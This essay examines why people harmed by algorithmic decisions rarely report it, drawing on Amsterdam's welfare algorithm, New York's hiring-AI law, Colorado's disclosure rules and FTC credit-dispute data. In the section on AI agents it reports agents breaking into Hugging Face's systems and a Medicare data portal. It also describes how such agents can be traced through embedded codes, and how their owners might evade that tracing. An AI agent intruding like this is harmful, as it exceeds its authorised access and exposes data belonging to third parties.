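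The records accurately describe the drivers who supplied them, but those 45 drivers were recruited through one union and may not be typical of Colorado drivers. They contributed about 1,700 rides each on average, and researchers would learn little about other drivers from another thousand rides by the same person. Organisers told the researchers that many drivers were too wary to sign up. By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the country had joined. The larger group helps, but all of them were still volunteers.

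In June 2024 Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75. Since February 2025 it has required rideshare companies to show drivers and passengers, on a single screen after each trip, how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with directly affecting legislation, but Calacci and colleagues could not trace any specific phrase in the bill to the data, although union organisers said it had helped with the wording. The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on the take rate.

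The evidence of influence comes from an interview with two organisers. They barely criticised FairFare, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the union wanted to keep working with them. One of the researchers is also a part-time organiser for the union. The organisers found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80 percent or more, especially useful for supporting drivers' stories. When the averages did not support their argument, they looked for other data.

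Refused loan applicants could do something similar by pooling their credit files. They would soon notice how many files listed someone else's default, without any help from the lender. But they wouldn't have the files of approved applicants, so they couldn't tell whether these errors were more common among refused applicants.

### What impact assessments require

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of a system's likely effects on people, usually done before the system is used. It would be a natural time to ask those people what they think, but the rules in Canada and the European Union do not require it.

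The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an assessment and release the final results before putting an automated decision system into production, and to update the assessment when the system's functions change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. One section covers consultations. Guidance on peer review from the Government of Canada (2025) recommends including "stakeholders from impacted groups" in consultations "where possible".

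From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies, and private firms that use AI to score people's credit, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers must describe the groups the system is likely to affect, the harms those groups might suffer and the arrangements for complaints, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. A lender in Europe would have to consider people like the courier, but the article would not require it to speak to any of them. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

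Canada's immigration department left applicants out of its assessment of the algorithm it uses to process visitor visa applications. The algorithm sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility, while officers make all the refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's assessment with applicants' posts on Reddit. The department had consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. It rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer.

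One applicant on Reddit had a job offer that the employer would not hold open. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but her family had already been refused visas once, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Another person's friend had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover despite having C$1,500 for the stop. Applicants compared waiting times and tried to guess how much money in the bank would be enough.

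These posts show months of waiting with no way to plan, a kind of harm that a department could easily overlook if it asked only professionals. They don't prove that the department's rating was wrong. People who get a visa quickly have little reason to write about it, and only about 5 percent of the posts that Das and colleagues collected came from discussions specifically about visitor visas. Officers decide every refusal, so the algorithm may have had nothing to do with the refused layover.

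Publishing the assessments still has some value. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research in which the World Privacy Forum spoke to an immigration lawyer who reads the assessments to learn how algorithms affect decisions about his clients.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted affected people, tested its algorithm for bias and let journalists examine the results. The city wanted the algorithm, Smart Check, to select which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to do fewer investigations and find more errors. After a national scandal over false fraud accusations, it was also anxious to be fair.

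In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises its three objections:

- variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model;
- processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate (the council's letter put fraud at about 3 percent of applications);
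- the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and carried on.

The city tested for bias by comparing what share of each group the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones. The Dutch fared worse on a different measure. Among the people the model flagged, 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch had done nothing that warranted investigation. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

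To correct the bias, the developers had the model weight past cases differently depending on the applicant's nationality. This worked on the test data, but when they tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, the bias reversed.

| Who screened the applications | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |
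| First model, on test data | 30 percent likelier for non-Dutch applicants | 14 percent likelier for men |
| Reweighted model, on test data | About equal | More for men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22 percent likelier for women |

Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, with little change in how often they turned up a real problem. One likely reason is that the model flagged people too readily, because the developers had trained it on past investigations, more than half of which had been justified, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as clearly.

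The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, but its numbers also came from the city, which ran the tests for Lighthouse and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would mean that the pilot had no side-by-side comparison to show which performed better. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

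Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council endorsed the decision the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased.

The Participation Council was right to worry about discrimination, although the pilot showed bias in a different direction from the first tests. Its advice changed the list of variables, but the decision changed only after another twenty months and a failed pilot. No bias test could confirm or refute the council's objection about proportionality. Even an unbiased model would have processed the data of many honest people to find a few dishonest ones, and whether that is acceptable is a political question.

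### Mapping failures from an algorithm register

The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register still has an entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*. The entry marks the system as out of use but lists more equal treatment of different groups on almost all sensitive characteristics among its advantages. It does not include how the pilot turned out.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how much an outsider can learn from such a register. They picked Avola, a tool that applies welfare law to each case and advises caseworkers in a Dutch municipality on who is eligible. Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two from an ombudsman's office and two from civil-society organisations. Six of them drew maps of who controls Avola, who checks it and where information flows.

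The researchers combined the maps and analysed them with a method from industrial safety. Analysts start from a loss that everyone wants to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of benefits, and work out which actions or omissions could lead to it. In one resulting scenario, which would be familiar to the courier, a citizen's official record is out of date, so Avola gives the wrong advice, and a caseworker who trusts the software accepts it. The citizen complains, but the complaint goes to the same caseworker. If nobody tallies the complaints, the developer never learns about the problem.

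This is a scenario, and the study does not show that it has happened to anyone. No welfare claimants took part. De Troya and colleagues argue, reasonably, that ombudsmen and campaigners can connect claimants' experience with the expertise needed to make a case. But the ombudsman's own staff complained that the maps left out the human side.

The researchers also read the municipality's unpublished human-rights assessment of Avola. Such assessments are supposed to involve citizens and civil society, but the municipality had lacked the capacity to do that. It had not tracked error rates either, though it could have estimated them from a random sample of 300 decisions. According to the assessment, errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

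### Is consultation worth the trouble?

A sceptic could conclude that consultation is mostly for show. Canada's immigration department consulted lawyers and academics, and Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check after its panel told it to stop. The panel's fifteen members also can't represent the roughly 35,000 people who were receiving welfare in Amsterdam by the end of 2024, and a project manager thought they would never have approved Smart Check, whatever the evidence. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council, saying that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). Until a replacement was ready, it would consult organisations that represent claimants, without an ordinance governing the consultation.

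The complaint about representativeness matters most when someone uses a panel to estimate how common a harm is or how many people support a policy. Those estimates should come from a random sample. A panel can still be useful for spotting things that others have missed, and the person who spots them doesn't have to be typical. One council member's doubts about year of birth are as easy to check as a thousand people's. Colorado's drivers saw at once that the QR codes could lose them their jobs, which had not occurred to a team of researchers who were on their side. The British survey supports this too, since people who had never depended on the benefit misjudged claimants' views even when they were paid for accuracy.

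Tokenism is harder to answer, because no method of choosing members can make a city follow their advice. It helps if members put their advice in writing before the results are in. Amsterdam's council did this, so anyone can compare its letter of March 2022 with what happened in the pilot.

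## Why most affected people never report

A random sample of affected people includes those who would never have complained on their own, who are probably the majority. To send a lender a report about its model, wrongly refused applicants have to learn that a model was involved, suspect that it made a mistake, find somewhere to complain, and decide that complaining is worth the trouble and the risk.

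Suppose half of the lender's 600 wrongly refused applicants know that a model scored them. Of those 300, 40 percent suspect a mistake, which leaves 120. Half of the 120 find the complaints form, and half of those who find it fill it in. The lender receives

600 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 30

reports, a reporting rate of 5 percent. The percentages are invented, and a real lender would see only the 30 reports, mixed in with complaints from people it was right to refuse.

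The losses at each step in this chain multiply, so few reports arrive even though no single step looks disastrous. If the lender told every applicant about the model and changed nothing else, it would get 60 reports, and 540 wrongly refused people would still not report. Making the form impossible to miss would alone have the same effect. Doing both would bring in 120 reports, or one for every five wrongful refusals.

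An applicant can complain about a refusal without knowing that a model was behind it. The complaint may get the decision changed, but the employee who handles it has no particular reason to record it as evidence about the model. The example therefore treats these complaints as lost evidence.

The second step depends on what people expected. The courier has never missed a payment, so a refusal for "credit history" looks odd. Someone who missed two payments years ago will probably find the same refusal believable, even though they should still have got the loan under the lender's rules.

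### Two complaints in New York

New York City has tried to enforce its law on hiring algorithms largely by waiting for complaints. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they will use the software and what it assesses. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced these rules since July 2023. It can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

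In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told a City Council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. Mayuga also acknowledged that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to acquire any (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). That December the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received two complaints, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary of the audit.

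The auditors tested the complaint channel by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as job applicants with a grievance. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The vendor's summary lists 12 calls, which is too few to measure the failure rate precisely but enough to show that the channel often failed. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's website had no explicit instructions for complaints about hiring software, and the city's records did not identify most of the test calls as such complaints.

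If genuine callers fared like the auditors, eight of them would have been enough to produce two complaints. But even a perfect helpline might not have raised the number by much, because applicants can rarely see a violation of this law. If an employer skips the required notice, its applicants don't know that it used such a tool. Bias is also hard to see, because it is a difference between groups' success rates and each applicant knows only their own result. The city should therefore expect about two complaints in two years whether or not the tools are fair, so the count is almost no evidence either way.

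The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the quality of the audits, the independence of whoever did them and how the companies posted them. That was more possible violations than two years of complaints had revealed. These findings don't show that the tools treated anyone unfairly, since a company can publish a poor audit of a fair tool.

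Timko and Schmidt explain that the department took the names of the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled of companies with published audits. An employer that ignored the law would not be on such a list. An employer might also believe that the law didn't apply to it, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Employers make that assessment themselves, and applicants cannot check it.

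The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for clearer instructions and better tracking. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare. That is a pity, because it could do so without much expense by asking a few hundred recent job applicants whether they had received a notice, whether they had suspected a problem and whether they knew where to complain. The answers would show at which of these steps most people drop out.

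Enforcement may now depend less on complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a city department with a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division that will help it pursue data-based investigations. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers that the quiet so far doesn't mean they are safe, because structured reviews can find violations that individual complaints don't.

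New York has a similar gap in its own use of AI. The Comptroller's 2026 follow-up audit found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and no formal process for public concerns about them (City & State, 2026). Someone who thinks a city agency's algorithm has treated them badly therefore can't reliably look up whether the agency uses one.

### What a notice has to tell people

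Colorado is about to require more of companies that use AI to make important decisions. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. A deployer must give notice that it uses such a system before the system influences a decision. If the result is bad for the applicant, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language, explain the system's part in it and set out the person's rights. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including:

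- the system's name and version;
- the company that developed it;
- the types and sources of personal data it used.

The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and can request a review by someone with the authority to change the decision.

The source of the data would be the most useful item for a courier in Colorado. A courier who knows which credit bureau supplied it can request their file and find the stranger's default. The name of the developer would help too, because without it the courier can't tell whether applicants to other lenders have had trouble with the same model.

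Suppose the new notices raised the share of wrongly refused applicants who know about the model from 50 to 90 percent, and the explanations raised the share of that group who suspect a mistake from 40 to 80 percent. If the later steps stayed the same, the lender would receive 108 reports instead of 30, but 492 people would still not report. The increase could also be much smaller, because a deployer can satisfy the first duty with a prominent public notice or a link near the point where people apply, and many applicants will scroll past it.

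The law has gaps that affect applicants refused as the courier was. They can correct data but not "opinions, predictions, scores", so an applicant with an accurate file and an unreasonably low score has nothing to correct. They can get human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the running example, a manual check costs the lender $100, while a one-in-five chance of recovering a $300 loan is worth only $60. A lender could argue that a review at a loss is not commercially reasonable, and nobody yet knows whether the state would agree. The law also excludes content moderation, so it doesn't help someone whose post is removed.

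How useful the explanations are will depend partly on rules the state was still writing in late 2026. The first draft is dated 11 August, and the rules must be final before the law takes effect (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). That draft included detailed standards for what an explanation must contain (Byte Back, 2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October.

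One dispute is about how specific the reasons have to be. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on the October draft. An applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If told that the employer had recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, the applicant could check the record or argue that the employer had failed to count a relevant job. The phrase "credit history" in the courier's refusal email has the same weakness, because it doesn't identify the entry that led to the refusal.

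Businesses mainly object to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules before applying them. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A missing or unhelpful notice will often be neither egregious nor intentional, so some applicants may go without a proper explanation well into 2027.

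California's rules for automated decisions start on the same day but reach fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A lender could avoid them by having a loan officer who understands the score, reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado's rules would still cover that lender as long as the score affected the outcome. But people covered by California's rules can learn more, because they have a right to see the system's output about them and how the business used it. A refused applicant could find out their own score.

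Other states have moved more slowly on workplace notices. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI in employment decisions without telling employees. But the state has postponed the rules on how and when to tell them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices that name the tool and its data sources, but its legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give the main reason for an unfavourable decision.

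The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell people that they are subject to one. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly harms their interests. These provisions won't apply to credit scoring until the rules they depend on start in December 2027. Until then, a courier in Europe must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to know about significant decisions made entirely by automated means and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the score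 suggests.

### When someone else's agent is responsible

A refused applicant at least knows which lender to blame. Someone affected by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending messages, filling in forms or changing bookings, may not know who is responsible. If one traveller's agent cancels another traveller's seat, the second traveller sees only the cancellation. The screen doesn't show that an agent did it, whose agent it was or which company's model it used.

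Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how much public documents reveal about holding agents to account. Of the 63 documents they collected, 46 were research papers and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and policy frameworks. They recorded whether a reader could find particular functions in each document, such as a log of the agent's actions or a way to undo them. A document clearly showed "contestability" only if it described how a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review was not enough.

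| What the document describes | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Logs or other traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Ways to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The one clear case was a general paper on designing AI decisions that people can contest, and it did not describe a working agent. Yet 30 of the 63 documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties. Many developers and researchers evidently know that agents affect people other than their users, but they rarely write down what those people can do about it.

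The study can't show how many agents lack a complaints process, because companies may have processes they don't describe publicly. The researchers also chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and one person did most of the classification. But an unpublished complaints process is not much better than none for affected people such as the traveller with the cancelled seat, who can't use a form that only the airline's engineers know about.

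Even with a good reporting form, a complaint has to identify the agent it concerns. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard because the evidence is split between two parties. The affected person or organisation can see what the agent did and perhaps which internet address or user account it came from. The company that hosts the underlying language model has logs that link every request to a customer, but it can't see what the agent then did in the outside world.

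This happened in 2026 when an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began reconstructing it. OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in a test it was running. The connection became clear only when the two investigations met, because Hugging Face couldn't tell from the attack traffic whom to contact. Hugging Face had the staff and logs to investigate an intrusion, but an ordinary person who receives abusive messages from an agent has neither.

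Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent's behaviour to the model company's records. Suppose an agent keeps sending harassing messages to a shop's customers. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, replies with a message containing a distinctive code, for instance RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the message to its language model, so the code ends up in the model company's logs. The authorised body then gives the company the code and a short time window to search. The company finds the matching session in its logs and identifies which of its own customers is responsible. It can then warn that customer or cut them off.

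In the researchers' tests, codes of this kind identified the right session almost every time when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. A malicious owner could filter out strange codes or paraphrase incoming messages. For such cases, the researchers put the signal in the meaning of the content, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone. The agent can't discard this signal without losing information it needs for its task.

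The method works only if the model company keeps logs and cooperates, and it can't trace agents whose language model runs on their owner's computers. The agent must also still be active and read what the investigator sends, so the method is less useful to the traveller who discovers the cancelled seat a month later. The traveller can't start the search alone, because the company responds only to authorised bodies. This restriction is sensible, since stalkers could exploit a search that links a conversation to a customer, but it means that tracing an agent begins with a report to somebody willing to pursue it.

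Sometimes the affected people don't know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Patients could not report a breach that even the government hadn't heard about, so they would have made almost no complaints about it in July, whether it was trivial or serious.

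### The cost of complaining

People who know that something went wrong and where to report it may still have good reasons not to. Suppose the wrong refusal cost the courier $500, and the courier thinks a complaint has a 20 percent chance of recovering that loss. The complaint is then worth $100 on average. Collecting bank statements and filling in the form takes three hours, which the courier could have spent earning $25 an hour, so the expected gain from complaining is only $25.

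Now suppose the courier also believes there is a 5 percent chance that the lender will hold the complaint against them and offer worse terms on future loans, costing them $1,000. That risk costs $50 on average, which turns the $25 gain into a $25 loss. The courier's belief is enough to stop the complaint, even if the lender has no intention of punishing anyone.

This calculation leaves out the other 599 people. If the courier's report leads the lender to find the credit bureau's mistake, many of them could benefit, but the courier would gain nothing from that. Similarly, the lender is reluctant to check its refusals when most of the gain would go to applicants. A reporting system that relies on self-interest will therefore get fewer reports than would be best for everyone. An administrator can help by shortening the form or by paying people for reports that turn out to be useful, although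 payment would also attract bad reports.

Fear of retaliation is strongest when the affected person will need the same organisation again. The New York caller whom the helpline sent back to the employer is an extreme example, because a real applicant in that position would have had to accuse a company they might still want to work for. Similar worries may have kept some of Colorado's rideshare drivers from joining FairFare. Visa applicants who fear that one refusal will hurt their next application also have reason to be careful around officials, whether or not a complaint would count against them.

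California's new rules require the notice people receive beforehand to say that retaliation is prohibited, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. That may reassure some people, but a rejected job applicant would find it very hard to prove that a complaint caused the next rejection. Anonymous reporting gives better protection but makes the report harder to check, because the lender can't rerun the model on the courier's file without knowing whose file it is. An outside administrator could solve part of this problem by withholding the names and giving the lender a batch of files to recheck that mixes the complainants' files with others chosen at random.

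### Who stays silent

Researchers in other fields have measured under-reporting by comparing reports with an independent count of events. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that did this for harmful side effects of medicines. In the median study, 94 percent of the side effects that should have been reported were not. Serious reactions weren't reliably reported more often. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95 percent even for serious reactions.

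Most of those reporting systems relied on doctors and other professionals, who knew the system existed and did not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Refused loan applicants are unlikely to report much more often than they did. The invented lender's 5 percent is therefore a reasonable figure for illustration, although the medical studies do not show that it is right for loans.

Discrimination is a closer comparison, because the affected people report it themselves. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed about 25,500 people from ethnic minorities and immigrant families for its *Second European Union Minorities and Discrimination Survey* (2017). Among those who had felt discriminated against in the previous five years, only 12 percent had reported or complained about the most recent incident. About 71 percent of respondents did not know of any organisation that supports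 victims of discrimination, which suggests that many people don't get far enough to weigh the drawbacks of complaining. The survey counts only incidents that respondents perceived as discrimination. It would miss a job applicant who was rejected by a biased algorithm and never suspected bias, so the true reporting rate for AI decisions is probably lower.

Low reporting rates are harder to handle when they differ between groups of people. *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) examines how quickly residents tell their city about problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports might have few fallen trees, or residents who seldom report them. The researchers used duplicate reports to distinguish the two. After the first report, the city knows that the tree is there, so how quickly further reports arrive shows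 how readily people in that area report. In more than 100,000 reports from New York and 900,000 from Chicago, they found substantial differences between neighbourhoods that were related to residents' social and economic circumstances.

The method is hard to apply to loans because many people can report the same fallen tree, but only the courier can report being refused a loan. It could work for a driverless taxi that keeps blocking the same junction, or for a public post that a moderation system removes while many people are reading it.

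When some groups report less often than others, the reports can give a false picture of who is harmed. Suppose 300 of the lender's 600 wrongly refused applicants are fluent in English and 300 are not. In both groups, half know about the model and 40 percent of those suspect a mistake, which is 60 people per group. Among these, 40 percent of the fluent speakers report, but only 10 percent of the others do, because the form is in English. The lender receives 24 reports from fluent speakers and 6 from the others. The total is still 30 and the overall reporting rate is still 5 percent, but fluent speakers now appear to suffer four times as many wrong refusals.

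The group with more wrong refusals can even send fewer reports. If 200 of the wrongly refused applicants were fluent speakers and 400 were not, the same reporting rates would produce 16 reports from the fluent speakers and 8 from the others.

Translating the form would help, and Colorado's law requires notices and explanations to be reasonably accessible to people with limited English or disabilities. To find out whether translation worked, the lender would need to call a random sample from each group and ask who had reported. Without this or another outside measurement, a statistical correction for people who don't report has to assume the reporting rates the lender is trying to find out.

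## How often the reports are right

People also complain about correct decisions. The lender's model rightly refuses 2,400 applicants, and if 2.5 percent of them complain, there are 60 mistaken reports in addition to the 30 correct ones. Only a third of the 90 reports are then right, even though a wrongly refused applicant is twice as likely to complain as a rightly refused one.

The mistaken reports outnumber the correct ones because there are four times as many rightly refused applicants. Before anyone complains, the odds that a given refusal is wrong are 600 to 2,400, or 1 to 4. A complaint multiplies those odds by the ratio between the two groups' reporting rates:

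(1 ÷ 4) × (5 ÷ 2.5) = 1 ÷ 2,

which means one wrong refusal for every two right ones. Statisticians call the multiplier, here 2, a likelihood ratio. It measures how much a report is worth as evidence about the case it describes. If both groups complained at the same rate, the multiplier would be 1, and a complaint would tell the lender nothing about whether that refusal was wrong.

Checking all 90 cases would cost the lender $9,000 and recover 30 good loans worth $9,000 in total. A lender interested only in profit would be indifferent, and ten more mistaken complaints would give it a reason to stop reading complaints. People who send mistaken complaints may be sincere. For example, an applicant may believe that a good salary outweighs recent missed payments when, under the lender's rules, it does not.

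How many reports are right also depends on what the lender wants to learn from them. The lender refused all 90 applicants, so every report is right that a refusal happened, and 30 are right that it was a mistake. Suppose 20 of those 30 applicants had a stranger's default on their credit files, and the model approves them once the files are corrected. The model then misjudged only the other ten. An evaluator who defined the system as the model alone would count ten of the 90 reports against it, while one who included the credit data would count 30.

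Reports also have to be independent for the lender to add them together. Say a manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the credit bureau is mixing up customers, and that each independent report of a stranger's default triples the odds. Three such reports raise the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75 percent. But if two of the applicants copied the third's letter without looking at their own files, the three letters count as one report, and the probability rises only to 25 percent.

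### Disputed entries in credit files

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has tested the kind of report the courier would make. For its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), 1,001 people went through their files from the three national credit bureaus with a trained helper. When they found a possible error that could affect their credit score, the helper encouraged them to dispute it through the ordinary legal process, in which the bureau checks with the company that supplied the information.

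About a quarter of the participants, 262 people, filed a dispute, and the bureaus changed something for 206 of them. Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee that the study had treated any change as confirming the error. That is a generous standard, and the success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success.

| What counts as a correct report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person got at least one change | 206 of 262 people | 79% |
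| A disputed file got at least one change | 399 of 572 files | 70% |
| The bureau changed a disputed account entry | 395 of 708 entries | 56% |
| The bureau changed a disputed debt-collection entry | 267 of 502 entries | 53% |
| The bureaus acted on everything the person disputed | 97 of 262 people | 37% |

Someone who disputes several entries has several chances to be right about at least one. If they dispute three, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being changed, the probability of at least one change is 87.5 percent. The rates for single entries, which are a little over half, are therefore a better guide to how far to trust a single allegation.

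Even those figures don't measure exactly how many people were right. A bureau that can't confirm an account with the company that supplied it removes the account, whether or not the debt was real. An error can also stay on a report because the supplier insists it is correct. The 56 people who got no change at all may have been mistaken, or the company may have repeated its own error. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC questioned 121 people whose disputes had remained at least partly unresolved. Of these, 37 now accepted the information as correct and 84 still believed that some of it was wrong, though half of the 84 planned to give up the dispute.

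People who correctly report an error can still be wrong about its consequences. Of the 206 people who got a change, 129 saw their credit score move, and for more than half of those the largest change was under 20 points. Only 52 people moved into a better risk category, which could get them a cheaper car loan. So about a quarter of the people with a confirmed error had one that was likely to matter to a car lender. According to the FTC, only about one participant in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

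For the courier's lender, "the default isn't mine" and "you should have given me the loan" are therefore separate claims. Even when the bureau confirms the first, rerunning the application on the corrected file will still produce a refusal in many cases.

The FTC studied credit files, not AI decisions, but its results apply quite directly to a model that reads those files. They apply less well to a complaints form. The participants had a trained helper, who presumably talked some of them out of weak disputes and helped others find errors they would have missed. Only 3.9 percent of the people invited took part. The FTC compared them with people who hadn't responded and found the two groups similar on most factors that might affect credit scores, so it expected any bias to be modest. But the comparison couldn't show whether people who already suspected an error were more likely to join.

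### Judging a decision by its result

Participants in the FTC study mostly disputed entries that counted against them, so the study couldn't estimate how often errors make someone's credit look better than it should. An applicant whose file omits a default has no reason to report it, and neither does one who got a loan because of a stranger's good record.

People may also judge the same procedure fair when the outcome favours them and unfair when it does not, a tendency called outcome favourability bias. It distorts judgments much more than reports of fact. A refusal can easily influence the courier's view of whether the model is fair, but it does not change whether a default belongs to the courier.

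An experimenter can isolate the bias by giving everyone the same description of a scoring model, telling a random half that it approved them and the other half that it refused them, and asking both groups how fair it is. The groups differ only in the outcome, so the gap between their average ratings measures its effect. A lender can't approve loans at random, but it can compare the fairness ratings of applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those of applicants who scored just below, since the two groups are nearly identical except for the decision they received.

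The bias could mislead a lender that tracked applicants' fairness ratings over time. Suppose approved applicants rate the model 6 out of 7 on average and refused applicants rate it 3. With 7,000 approvals and 3,000 refusals, the overall average is 5.1. If the lender lowers its cut-off and approves 8,000 people, including riskier applicants it would have refused before, the average rises to 5.4, even if the model is no better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

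The lender shouldn't discount everything that refused applicants say, since all 600 wrongly refused people are among them. It could instead ask them for facts that somebody can check, such as which entry is wrong and what document shows it. Resentment is less likely to affect the answers to those questions than the answer to "Were you treated fairly?" Nobody is likely to report errors in applicants' favour, so the lender would have to check a random sample of its approvals to find them.

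### Patients' accounts and hospital records

Reports by non-experts have also been tested in medicine. *Patient safety in primary care*, a review, describes a survey in which 29 percent of 2,582 hospital patients reported negative effects of their care. Physicians reviewed those cases and classified 71 percent as adverse events, the medical term for harm that results from care. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the patients had been in Massachusetts hospitals and had identified harms that other methods might have missed.

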